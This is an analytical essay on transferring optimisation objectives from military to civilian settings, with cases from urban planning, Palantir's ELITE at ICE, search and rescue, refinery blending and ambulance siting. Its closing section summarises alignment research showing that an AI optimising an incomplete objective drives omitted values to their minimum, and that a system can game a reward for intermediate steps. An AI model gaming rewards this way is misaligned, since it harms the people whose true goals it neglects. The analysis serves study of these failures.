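|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model tries to cover too much and serve too many purposes | Ambition, partly from defense |
| Grossness | The results are too coarse for actual decisions | Data and computing limits |
| Hungriness | The model needs enormous amounts of data | Weak city data |
| Wrongheadedness | The model behaves differently from what its builders believe | Weak theory |
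| Complicatedness | Too many parts interact for anyone to follow | Ambition and weak theory |
| Mechanicalness | Rounding and repeated approximation cause errors | Computing limits |
| Expensiveness | The model costs more than its answers are worth | Cost |

The amount of data a model needs grows quickly as modelers add detail. A model with 100 zones, 10 types of household and 10 types of housing has 10,000 combinations. A survey of 20,000 households, which would be large for a city, supplies an average of two households per combination. If the modelers add five age groups to make the model more realistic, most combinations will have no data.

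Lee concluded that the models had achieved none of the goals set for them. For every purpose that modelers offered, he thought there was either a cheaper way to achieve it or a more socially useful question to ask. Better computers could not answer the second criticism, which was about how the problem had been defined. He advised planners to start from a particular policy problem instead of looking for a use for a method, and to keep their models simple.

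Defense work can explain only some of this. According to von Hoffman, the systems approach brought from the military the ideas of a single structure for the whole analysis and a central command to act on the results. The single structure encouraged models that covered everything. The idea of a central command assumed a client that cities didn't have, because power was divided among many agencies and elected officials, and residents were demanding more say. Weapons planners could also treat the objects in their models as theirs to arrange, but city planners couldn't treat tenants that way.

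But many of the models Lee criticized had a civilian origin. According to a passage quoted in *A physiology-inspired framework for holistic city simulations*, the first land-use models of the 1960s were meant to supply the population and employment figures for regional traffic forecasts. They drew on urban economics and on "social physics", which applies formulas like the law of gravity to the movement of people. Highway planners did not need to think of the city in military terms to arrive at huge models that required a lot of data.

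Local politics was also an obstacle. Light points out that demolishing housing is certain to provoke fierce resistance from residents, whether or not it brings economic development. In *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management*, Brewer (1972) draws the main lesson from five attempts at urban analysis that the major constraints were political, economic, administrative and operational. Universities did not do much better than defense companies. *Not Well Advised*, a book about academic advice to cities, reports that strikingly little of the advice had any effect, and that the larger and more ambitious efforts seemed to have the least. The comparison is loose, since some professors used the same techniques, but it suggests that outsiders with big plans would have struggled in city government whatever their background.

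### The modelers' defense

Modelers could reply that they had started too early. In *Computer Simulation in Urban Research*, Crecine (1967) thought that a lack of data was holding back simulations of urban growth, but that the prospects for simulating government decisions were good. Computing costs fell quickly. By the early 1970s, the team that built a housing simulation based on Detroit found its running costs almost trivial, although five years earlier they could hardly have afforded to test policies with it.

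This answers Lee's complaints about expense and coarse results well, but more detail brought a new difficulty. *Inverting normative city theories and computational urban models* (2017) cites a paradox described by Michael Batty, a leading urban modeler, in which a model becomes harder to validate and less likely to reproduce the situation it describes as it becomes more detailed. Some later modelers gave up precise forecasts and used their models to explore what might happen under different assumptions. That use is reasonable, but San Francisco's planners needed much more to decide which buildings to clear.

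Another defense is that the work left cities with better data. The San Francisco volume shows that the consultants compiled a great deal, which planners could use whether or not they trusted the simulation. This defense would be stronger with evidence that the data changed planners' decisions. The data's value also depends on the problem the city collected them to address. A housing department can use an inventory of buildings to decide where to send inspectors, but to find out what happened to displaced families, it would have to follow them to their new addresses, including those outside the city.

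## Defense data software in policing, immigration and health care

San Francisco's planners had no practical way to follow displaced families to their new addresses. Government agencies can now buy software that does this, and the best-known seller is the American company Palantir. According to Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, it began in 2003 by building counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies. It later sold to businesses, which it says "often faced fundamentally similar challenges in working with data". The defense analysts Light studied believed something similar about complex systems.

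Palantir's software now helps American immigration officers find people to arrest, British police search their records, and English hospitals plan operations. Critics often say the company has carried the logic of military targeting into civilian life. Whether they are right depends partly on which parts of the software contain an objective.

### Links, maps and rankings

Palantir's two main products are Gotham, which grew out of its intelligence work, and Foundry, which it built for companies. Palantir advertises Gotham for "the modern battlespace", but police and other civilian agencies also use it. A manufacturer might use Foundry to combine its orders, stock and repair records. Both organize raw records around recognizable things, such as people, vehicles and addresses, and the links between them.

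In Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025), Nicole Bennett, who studies how governments use data, writes that an investigator can search scattered records for people with a certain tattoo or immigration status and do in hours what used to take weeks.

| Part of the software | What it does | Does it contain an objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Matches records that seem to describe the same person | Partly, because someone must trade false matches against missed ones |
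| Searching and mapping | Shows whatever fits the user's filters | No, but the filters determine who appears |
| Scoring and ranking | Puts people, places or tasks in order | Yes |
| Scheduling | Assigns officers, beds or operating rooms | Yes |

A setting for linking records that suits one use could do harm in another. An intelligence agency hunting a bomber may accept 50 false matches to avoid missing a true one, because analysts check each match before anyone acts. But a hospital that wrongly merges two patients' records might give one of them the other's medicine. There is no public evidence that Palantir has carried such a setting from one customer to another, but outside testers would do well to check.

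In a reply to human rights groups, Palantir (2020) said it provides tools for combining and analyzing information its customers can already access, and doesn't collect the information itself. This is a fair description of software that links and searches data. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, accept that nobody would blame Microsoft if border agents misused a spreadsheet, but argue that software custom-built for deportation is different. How much it differs depends mostly on what it ranks.

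### Where ICE sends its officers

Palantir has run the case management system of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2014. In April 2025 ICE ordered an extension called ImmigrationOS. In its justification, posted on HigherGov as *Investigative Case Management*, ICE gives priority to members of international criminal organizations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas, and asks for deportations that take less time and money.

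ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). The exact contractual link between the two is unclear. 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, a report based on a leaked user guide and court testimony, describes a map of people whom ICE may want to detain. Officers can select people individually or by drawing a shape around an area. Each person has a file with a photo, a date of birth and an "address confidence score" out of 100, which depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The sources include the Department of Health and Human Services.

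The score concerns whether someone lives at an address. It doesn't measure whether ICE may deport that person, which the guide tells officers to confirm before they act.

An ICE officer identified as JB testified that officers using the map would go to a denser population and skip a house with one pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lived there. The pins can represent a wide group. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, testimony showed that an "immigration nexus" could be little more than some past contact with immigration authorities, and could include people who had since become citizens. Another officer testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

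An invented example shows what these rules do together. A team has one morning and can visit either a house or an apartment complex. The house is the recorded address of one person with a final deportation order, and the address has a 90 percent chance of being right. The complex has 40 pins, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, and one in ten of the people they represent is deportable.

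| Expected number of people | House | Apartment complex |
|---|---|---|
| On the map and living there | 0.9 | 20 |
| Deportable | 0.9 | 2 |
| Not deportable | 0 | 18 |

The map makes the complex easy to find. A team with a quota will choose it because going there adds more to the team's total, whether the team counts pins or deportable people. The team will choose the house only if it gives priority to the person with a deportation order or considers the trouble it causes the other 18.

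The quota's origin is disputed. Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025) reports that Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a national target of 3,000 arrests a day, but the administration told an appeals court that no formal policy required this. Denying a formal policy doesn't contradict the testimony about one team's verbal orders.

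Palantir and ICE both describe ELITE more narrowly than the officers did. In a letter to the digital rights group EFF, Palantir (2026) wrote that it cares about how and where customers use its products. According to EFF, Palantir says ICE uses ELITE to find likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. EFF responds by citing JB's testimony and the guide's instructions for turning off filters to display everyone in a "Special Operations" dataset, a group that ICE's leadership defines in advance.

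The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, gives a still narrower description. In its official inventory of AI uses, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE) describes a language model that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and adds that officers check the results before acting. DHS and the officers may be describing different parts of the same product. The language model may only clean up addresses, while ordinary software draws the map and calculates the score. But DHS also states in the entry that ELITE produces "enriched leads", and officers use these leads to plan operations.

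The best evidence about the consequences comes from a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. Officers pulled a woman from a van and, according to her lawyers, arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop arresting people in Oregon without warrants unless they were likely to escape, as NHPR's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports. His written opinion described officers as "casting dragnets" and cited an officer's testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate". The ruling was preliminary, and the testimony was the officer's impression rather than a measurement of accuracy.

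The case also doesn't show how much ELITE mattered. JB suggested that officers had used it to generate leads for the raid, but an officer who called the site "target rich" was referring to license plates they had checked there. The judge concluded that ICE had chosen Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there, and ICE could have known that without any software.

Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, find no public information about ELITE's accuracy or about how officers must check its results. A useful evaluation would verify a random sample of addresses. It would also compare operations planned with and without ELITE, counting how many of the people officers stopped were deportable and how many fell within ICE's stated priorities.

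### Searching phones in Britain

British police are at an earlier stage. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports plans for forces to share much more data with each other. Tools being developed with Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyze data from mobile phones. Bedfordshire Police has already tried a Palantir system called Nectar, which combines the force's separate records. The force says it is a way to find people at risk sooner, but civil liberties groups object to how much sensitive information it combines.

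Software that searches a phone ranks messages by how relevant they seem to an investigation, so its objective depends on how relevance is defined. An intelligence analyst may mainly want signs of a plot, but the law in England and Wales requires criminal investigators to follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as toward one. Prosecutors must also disclose material that could help the defense.

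Suppose a suspect's phone holds 40,000 messages, of which 60 suggest guilt and 20 support an alibi. A tool returns 300 messages, including 54 that suggest guilt and 2 that support the alibi. It has found 90 percent of the evidence against the suspect and 10 percent of the evidence for him, but it would get an excellent score on a test that counted only incriminating messages.

An objective from intelligence work could do harm in a criminal case in this way, but the public evidence doesn't show that Palantir's tools have this fault. There is also no published evaluation of the phone tools in regular use. The police could test the tools on phones from closed cases before investigators rely on the results.

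### Operating rooms and waiting lists in England

In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, chose a group led by Palantir to build its Federated Data Platform. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Palantir had already worked on the health service's pandemic data in 2020. The platform uses Palantir's Foundry software, and hospital staff use it to see who is waiting for treatment, fill gaps in operating schedules and find patients who are ready to go home.

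Hospitals are short of beds and operating time. Doctors rank patients by clinical urgency, and the government judges hospitals largely by waiting times. Its standard, which health officials set years before Palantir arrived, is that 92 percent of patients on the waiting list should have waited no more than 18 weeks.

These measures can still mislead. In eight hours, an operating room can fit eight one-hour operations or two four-hour ones. Counting patients treated favors the short operations, even if the two people who need long ones are in more pain. But this mistake would come from the health service's own targets, and a hospital that schedules operations on paper could make it too.

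NHS England reports that hospitals using the platform have done extra operations and discharged patients sooner. These results come mostly from before-and-after comparisons, and a hospital that adopts new software may also have hired staff or received money to shorten its waiting list. Researchers could get a much better estimate of the platform's effect by comparing early adopters with similar hospitals that had not yet joined, since hospitals joined at different times.

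Some local health managers have doubted that the platform improves on what they already had. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, opposes Palantir's role mainly because of the company's military and immigration work and the risk that patients will lose trust. Palantir replies that the health service controls the data and that the software helps patients. Neither argument depends on how the platform ranks anyone.

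### Whether the targeting logic came from defense

To prove that Palantir carried over a military objective, a critic would need to find the same ranking rule, default setting or measure in a defense product and a civilian one, and show that it suited the military use but not the civilian use. Company documents or software code might provide the evidence.

Most of the public evidence is about vocabulary. According to its guide, ELITE helps with "high-value targets", and 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* quotes a contract for "complete target analysis of known populations". This language suggests how ICE and its contractor think about the people on the map. But police also talk about targets, and using the same words as the military doesn't prove that ICE has the same objective. These objectives came from the customer, since ICE's leaders chose the special operations groups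 and its managers apparently gave the order for eight arrests.

A transfer inside ICE is better documented. Palantir's work there mainly served criminal investigators until 2025, when it expanded to the officers who carry out deportations. An investigator usually starts with a suspect and gathers records, whereas an officer using the map can start with records and look for people. Leads that are usually wrong do little harm if a detective spends a week checking each one, but much more if a team with a daily quota acts on them the same morning. If ICE kept the investigators' tolerance for weak leads, it carried over an assumption about who would use the software, as the county in the measles example did when it gave its planning tool to a clerk. This seems more likely than an inherited military objective, though nobody has published the settings that would confirm it.

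The charge is therefore well supported in one sense. Palantir built a tool that helps ICE officers choose targets, and officers described using it to choose places with many possible targets. But it remains unproven that this targeting logic came from the battlefield. There is too little evidence to judge whether British police use it, and little sign of it in the English hospital platform.

Other objections to ELITE may be sound, but they would apply even if its ranking were perfect. Fortune (2026) reports that ELITE uses data from Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) found that the government had never published a legally required privacy assessment, and that new officers got access before passing background checks. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues question whether ICE could lawfully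 give Palantir the ImmigrationOS work without competing bids. Many people also oppose the deportation campaign itself.

### A changed purpose under European law

The European Union's AI Act addresses software that moves from military to civilian use. It matters for German states such as Hesse, whose police use Gotham, but it doesn't govern ICE or English hospitals. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a system loses this exemption if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and that whoever does so should make sure the system complies with the Act.

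The EU AI Act's requirements for a reused AI system depend on its new use. Under Article 6 and Annex III, high-risk uses include assessing whether a suspect will reoffend, assessing the risks posed by a migrant and deciding which emergency patients need care first. For these uses, the provider, usually the developer, must manage the risks (Article 9), use data that fit the setting (Article 10) and make human oversight possible (Article 14). New York needed a similar data requirement when it used a model that left out busy fire companies in the South Bronx.

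Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers customers who repurpose a system. Suppose a police force buys AI software to search case files and then sets it up to score suspects' risk of reoffending. The force has changed the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Because the new use is high-risk, the force takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must supply information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

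This rule would require someone to recheck the tool after a transfer, but it has gaps. The Act's test is the tool's purpose, which can stay the same while the objective changes. An agency that stopped looking up named people and began searching for crowded buildings could say that its purpose was still to locate people for deportation. A score that follows simple rules written by people may not count as AI. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task, and DHS's description of ELITE as a tool for extracting addresses would fit that exemption well. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and European data protection law counts some automated predictions of a person's location as profiling.

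The Act would probably regulate the hospital platform less strictly. Annex III doesn't mention ordinary scheduling of operations, although software that qualifies as a medical device can be high-risk under a separate provision.

None of the high-risk duties, including the provider's duties under Article 25, apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

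### The American rule

The United States has no comparable law. Federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, which does not cover national security systems. An AI use is "high-impact", according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. DHS classified 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact.

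The memorandum already places the duties on the agency using the system, so it doesn't need an equivalent of Article 25. But the agency also judges whether its own use is high-impact. The rules presume that systems in ELITE's category are high-impact, yet DHS determined that ELITE was not, which freed ICE from the extra requirements. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge that decision.

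DHS reasons that officers investigate before they act, so the software's output is never the main basis for an arrest. Even if that is true of each arrest, the output could still be the main basis for choosing a neighborhood, which determines whom the officers meet. In Woodburn, even the individual checks were weak: officers linked the van's license plate to a name on a target list, then followed the van without confirming who was driving.

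## Transfers that worked, and what they had in common

Most of the transfers described so far failed, or left people arguing about whether they had. Studying only failures can't show what caused them, because successful transfers may have had the same features. The US Coast Guard, oil refineries and New York's ambulance service all made good use of methods that military analysts had invented or made popular.

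### How to update a search map

A US Navy research group began to develop search theory in 1942, when German submarines were attacking ships in the Atlantic. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined the next year and laid its foundations. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) describes the problem as he defined it. A searcher has a map of how likely the object is to be in each place, a formula for how the chance of spotting it grows with effort, and a limited amount of effort. The objective is to maximize the probability of finding the object.

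Koopman's simplest formula for the chance of spotting an object that really is in the search area is

*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*Wvt*/*A*</sup>,

where *W* is the width of the strip that the searcher effectively covers, *v* is the speed, *t* is the time and *A* is the area. An aircraft that covers a strip 2 miles wide at 100 miles an hour sweeps 1,000 square miles in five hours. If the area is also 1,000 square miles, the chance is 63 percent, because some strips overlap and leave gaps elsewhere. Another five hours raises it to 86 percent.

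A search that finds nothing is still informative. Suppose a boat has sunk in one of three squares, and a crew searching the right square has an 80 percent chance of finding it. The crew searches square A and finds nothing.

| Square | Probability before | Times the chance of missing the boat | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% × 0.2 = 10% | 17% |
| B | 30% | 30% × 1 = 30% | 50% |
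| C | 20% | 20% × 1 = 20% | 33% |

The numbers in the third column add up to 60 percent, so the planner divides each by 0.6 to make them total 100 percent. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The crew should now search B, and if that fails too, C becomes the best choice at 56 percent.

The result depends on the 80 percent figure. If the crew's sonar was broken, they learned nothing from searching A, and A is still the most likely square.

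### The search for Air France flight 447

This problem arose in the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. French investigators knew the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. Search crews listened for a month for the beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. A sonar search that August also failed. In 2010 oceanographers traced the floating bodies and debris backward along the currents and drew a rectangle that was supposed to have a 95 percent chance of containing the wreck, but the wreck was outside it.

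The investigators then asked a team of search analysts for a new map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team combined three maps. One treated every point in the circle as equally likely, and another was based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude. Each of these got a weight of 35 percent. The third, which showed where the bodies could have drifted from, got 30 percent because the currents were so uncertain. The more thoroughly ships had searched a place, the more the team then lowered its probability. They estimated that the ships would have had a 77 percent chance of hearing a beacon within range, allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed both of the plane's beacons.

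The analysts doubted the beacons, so they also drew a map that assumed neither had worked. On this map, one of the most likely places for the wreck was an area near the center of the circle, where the ships had already listened. The 2011 search began near the center and found the wreck within a week, about 14,000 feet down. When investigators later connected one of the beacons to a charged battery, it made no signal.

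Stone and colleagues believe that planning the 2010 search this way could have saved up to a year. They were judging their own work, and one find can't show how often the method succeeds. Searchers also used it for Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, but the seabed searches that ended in 2017 and 2018 did not find the aircraft. The willingness to doubt an earlier search may have mattered most in finding flight 447. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as already cleared.

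Better evidence comes from the Navy, which in the early 1970s borrowed back ideas from a computer system being developed for the Coast Guard. Frost and Stone report that 73 percent of 48 computer-planned searches for Soviet submarines succeeded, compared with 32 percent of 157 planned by hand. The gap was similar under other definitions of success. The comparison assumes that the two sets of searches were about equally difficult.

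### When the target wants to be found

Koopman's objective carried over well because the Navy, the Coast Guard and the French investigators all wanted to find something and could easily tell when they had. Their goals differed slightly, since a naval patrol also succeeded if an enemy ship turned back for fear of detection, while a rescue patrol succeeds only by finding people.

Rescue planners must also consider how long people can survive. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a missing sailor is in a life raft in one area and a 30 percent chance that he is in the water in another. An aircraft can search one area a day, with an 80 percent chance of finding him if he is there. In the raft, he will survive both days. In the water, he will still be alive during today's search but has only a 10 percent chance of lasting until tomorrow's.

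| Order of search | Chance of finding him today | Chance of finding him alive by tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Raft area first | 56% | 58% |
| Water area first | 24% | 80% |

A planner who follows Koopman's objective for today's flight will send the aircraft to the raft area, which is the wrong choice if the goal is to save the sailor. Frost and Stone suggest that rescuers should often instead maximize the chance of finding the person alive, and algorithms for this have existed since 1981.

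Unlike a submarine, a survivor can also help the searchers by signaling or staying in one place. But searchers can't always count on this help. Some lost children have kept quiet as searchers passed because they had learned to avoid strangers.

Other parts of the wartime work transferred less well. Koopman had designed barrier patrols to catch ships crossing a stretch of sea at a fairly predictable speed. In the Straits of Florida, a life raft may drift at four knots in the middle and less than two near the edges, so a barrier designed for one speed will miss many rafts drifting at the other.

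The Coast Guard first applied the theory to rescue around 1957, with simplified calculations that planners could do by hand. Some time after 1963, it added rules of thumb that contradicted the theory. Its computer planning did better. According to *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, by Kratzke, Stone and Frost, the Coast Guard's first system for updating probability maps dates from 1974, and work on a successor, SAROPS, started in 2003. Metron's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft, Ships, and People* credits SAROPS with helping to save scores of lives, but Metron is not a neutral source, since Stone and Kratzke worked there.

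The transfer to searches for people lost on land was much less complete. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, conclude that nobody seems to have made a comprehensive attempt to apply the theory there. Koopman's objective, a high probability of success, suited these searches, but they discuss some planners who aimed instead for a high probability of detection, which is the chance of spotting the person if he is in the area searched. This is a worse objective because it ignores how likely he is to be there. A team that combs a small wood with 95 percent detection has only a 9.5 percent chance of success if there is a 10 percent chance that the person is there. A quicker search with 50 percent detection, in a valley with a 60 percent chance of containing him, succeeds 30 percent of the time.

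### Blending gasoline

In 1958 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published a method for dividing search time among the squares of a map, and the Coast Guard later adapted it. Six years earlier, they and Robert Mellon had applied linear programming to gasoline blending. That transfer worked for a different reason. Linear programming has no built-in objective, so a refinery, which has no use for the Air Force's objective, can write its own.

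Suppose a refinery needs 10,000 barrels of gasoline with an octane rating of at least 90. It can mix a component rated 100, which costs $90 a barrel, with one rated 80, which costs $70. If *x* and *y* are the barrels of each, and octane ratings average out (in practice refiners use adjusted figures), the refinery has to

minimize 90*x* + 70*y*, subject to *x* + *y* = 10,000 and 100*x* + 80*y* ≥ 900,000.

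The answer is 5,000 barrels of each, at a cost of $800,000. The refinery enters new prices when they change, and a new octane requirement if it starts making premium fuel. Staff can test a sample of the blend and see the cost in the accounts, so mistakes soon become obvious, and the refinery pays for most of them.

Refineries could also raise octane with a lead compound. If this adds 5 points to the whole batch for $1 a barrel, the refinery needs only 2,500 barrels of the expensive component, and its total cost falls to $760,000. Lead in exhaust fumes harms children, but that harm doesn't appear in the refinery's accounts. Linear programming had worked very well for refineries, and it would have helped them use lead just as efficiently. American regulators began to restrict lead in gasoline in the 1970s, and refineries could add the limit to their programs as a constraint.

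### Brooklyn's ambulances

New York's ambulance study began in one Brooklyn hospital district, where ambulances waited at the hospital. Officials wanted to know whether a satellite garage in the area with the most calls would shorten response times. E. S. Savas, who had come to Mayor Lindsay's administration from IBM, used a computer simulation to study the question.

The simulation indicated that it would, and the city opened one as a trial. According to Green and Kolesar, the work also led to a more fundamental recommendation, which was to run ambulances separately from hospitals, spread them around each district and move them as the pattern of calls changed. This was possible because ambulances have to take patients to a hospital but don't have to wait there for the next call.

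Savas was not a defense analyst, so the military connection is loose. But his 1969 paper, *Simulation and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of New York's Emergency Ambulance Service*, presents the study as a practical result of applying "space-age methods" to a city's problems, and as New York's first use of computer simulation in making a decision.

Holloway (1972), in *New York City's Experience in Improving Ambulance Service*, reports that the city set up 17 ambulance outposts, but some failed because they lacked proper facilities for the crew and vehicle. Holloway, who ran the service, then chose sites more strictly. He also thought the number of calls per ambulance mattered more than distance, because on busy evenings all the ambulances in an area could be out at once. The service moved 13 ambulances from the night shift to the evening shift, and calls per ambulance fell from 6.1 to 5.4 in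 the evening and rose from 3.5 to 4.1 at night.

Nurses who screened doubtful calls made a bigger difference. Three of them turned away 75 to 80 calls in a daytime shift, about as many as 15 ambulances could handle, at roughly 5 percent of the cost. Callers who insisted still got an ambulance. Holloway says most of the others accepted the advice, but gives no figures on what happened to them afterward.

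The city still spreads out its ambulances, as Lelo de Larrea, Dolan and colleagues confirm in a later simulation study. Better locations help, but they can't make up for having too few ambulances, and the change did not permanently fix slow response times. City Journal's *EMS One More Time* puts the average response time in 1980 at about 18 minutes and quotes Savas as saying that service improved after each tragedy, with large amounts of new money, and then declined. West Side Rag (2025) reports that average response times rose again in the last fiscal year.

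### Four conditions and the cases that break them

These successes suggest four conditions for a sound transfer:

- The goal is the same in both settings.
- Users quickly find out whether the tool is working.
- The client suffers if the tool fails.
- Users can change the objective.

The table compares the successes with some of the transfers that failed or remain disputed.

| Case | Same goal? | Feedback | Who suffers from mistakes | Can users change the objective? |
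|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | Mostly | Clear, sometimes slow | Mainly the missing | Yes |
| Fuel blending | No | Quick | The refinery, and people who breathe the exhaust | Yes |
| Brooklyn ambulances | Roughly | Quick on waiting times | Patients | Yes |
| New York fire company closings | Roughly | Quick on response times, slow on losses | Residents | Partly |
| Crime forecasting | No | Quick but distorted | Residents | Partly |
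| Program budgeting | No | Slow | The public | Yes |
| San Francisco housing model | No | Slow | Tenants | With difficulty |

Fuel blending shows that a transfer can work even when the goal changes, if users can write a new objective. But users also need a reason to improve the objective and enough knowledge to do it. Being able to make changes was not enough in other cases. Fire chiefs could adjust RAND's allocation model, agency heads could state their own objectives under program budgeting, and ICE officers could turn off filters in ELITE, which widened the group of people on their maps.

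An organization can forget what it has learned about a model's flaws. After New York cut its police force in the late 1970s, the department noticed that RAND's patrol model underestimated delays because many calls needed more than one car, and it had the model corrected. Green and Kolesar found that by 2004 the staff no longer used the correction, although 30 to 40 percent of emergency calls still got several cars.

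For a transfer to work, it seems the client shouldn't gain from what hurts the people affected. The client itself probably doesn't have to suffer from mistakes, since patients and sailors are the ones who wait for ambulances and the Coast Guard, and both transfers worked. The Coast Guard gains nothing from a slow rescue. By contrast, New York's mayor needed the savings from closing fire companies, and an ICE team with a daily quota had a reason to go where it would stop many people who were not deportable.

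Crime forecasting fails the condition about quick feedback, because new police records came in every day but depended partly on where the software had sent officers. Searchers also learn only from places they have looked, but they allow for this. When they find nothing in one square, they raise the probability that what they are looking for is in the squares nobody has searched. Ensign and colleagues proposed a similar correction for police records.

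Someone also has to collect the feedback. According to HistoryNet, Philip Morse, who led the Navy's wartime research group, realized that an antisubmarine crew might see only one submarine in the whole war. No crew could learn much from its own experience, so the analysts studied all the crews' reports together. Nobody studied New York's fire losses this way before the city began closing fire companies.

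RAND's 1950 bomber study is a useful check because it involved no transfer. The Air Force was the client, would have suffered from a bad choice of bomber, and could reject the study's objective. The objective was still poor, and the study had no feedback from real attacks. This suggests that feedback on the actual goal matters more than the other conditions, but that is only a reasonable guess, since the cases are few and were chosen because their outcomes were already known.

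The Brooklyn study is the hardest success to explain this way. Like the fire closings, it relied on response time, and Holloway reports no evidence on whether more patients survived. It may have turned out better mainly because it moved ambulances toward the people calling for them, while the closings often removed fire companies from the neighborhoods with the most fires.

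## Why an objective is evidence only about the setting it was written for

AI researchers have shown mathematically how the same objective, such as a short response time, can be sound in one setting and harmful in another. Most of their results concern very simple settings and may not hold where the assumptions behind them fail.

### A part of the goal that never varied

At each of two hypothetical hospitals, nurses spend *a* hours a week treating patients and staff spend *b* hours on follow-up calls. An hour of calls does twice as much good as an hour of treatment, so the true value of a week is *a* + 2*b*, but a scheduling tool maximizes only *a*.

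At Hillview, a nurse has 10 hours for treatment, and a separate team always makes 5 hours of calls. Lakeside has no such team, and its nurse must divide 10 hours between treatment and calls, so *a* + *b* = 10.

| Hospital | Tool's choice | True value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillview | *a* = 10, with *b* fixed at 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Lakeside | *a* = 10, which leaves *b* = 0 | 10 | 20 |

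No one could have found the fault from Hillview's records. Every extra hour of treatment there added exactly one unit of value, so the tool would have passed any test, even if the calls had been useless. Its success at Hillview shows that treatment is worth increasing when the calls can't change, but it isn't evidence about what to do when they can.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

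Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on shared resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, as the calls did at Lakeside. This isn't always bad, since zero hours of calls would have been correct if treatment had been worth more than calls.

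They also prove that the omission must eventually do harm if two conditions hold. The first is that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. A machine that keeps improving its score on any incomplete objective will then eventually leave the person worse off than at the start.

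The paper's example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. The starting point below is invented.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
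|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises all the way, while the true value rises and then falls below where it began.

The theorems apply only where the machine can sacrifice the omitted attribute to improve its objective. At Hillview it couldn't, because the calls belonged to another team. A transfer can make a harmless omission harmful by removing whatever protected the missing attribute. A new option can do the same. The refineries' cost objective had never counted children's health, and that omission became harmful once they could add lead to gasoline.

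Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, or the person can replace the objective regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most. In their model, combining the two reaches the best possible state. But they admit that it is hard to make a machine leave alone many things that nobody has written down. Updating the objective requires someone who can see the true value and has the authority to act on it, and a machine that changes the world slowly enough for that person to keep up.

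An objective can also go wrong by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small reward for a useful step can produce the worst possible outcome. Suppose a laboratory system waits 100 days on average for materials, runs a one-day preparatory test at a loss of 1 unit, and then takes a day to produce a result worth 100. It gains about 0.97 units a day. The designer, knowing that tests lead to results, awards 5 points for each test. If the system can repeat the test every day, it earns 5 points a day by doing only that, compared with about 1.03 for completing the work, and the laboratory loses 1 unit a day. If each batch of materials allowed only one test, the same 5 points would do no harm.

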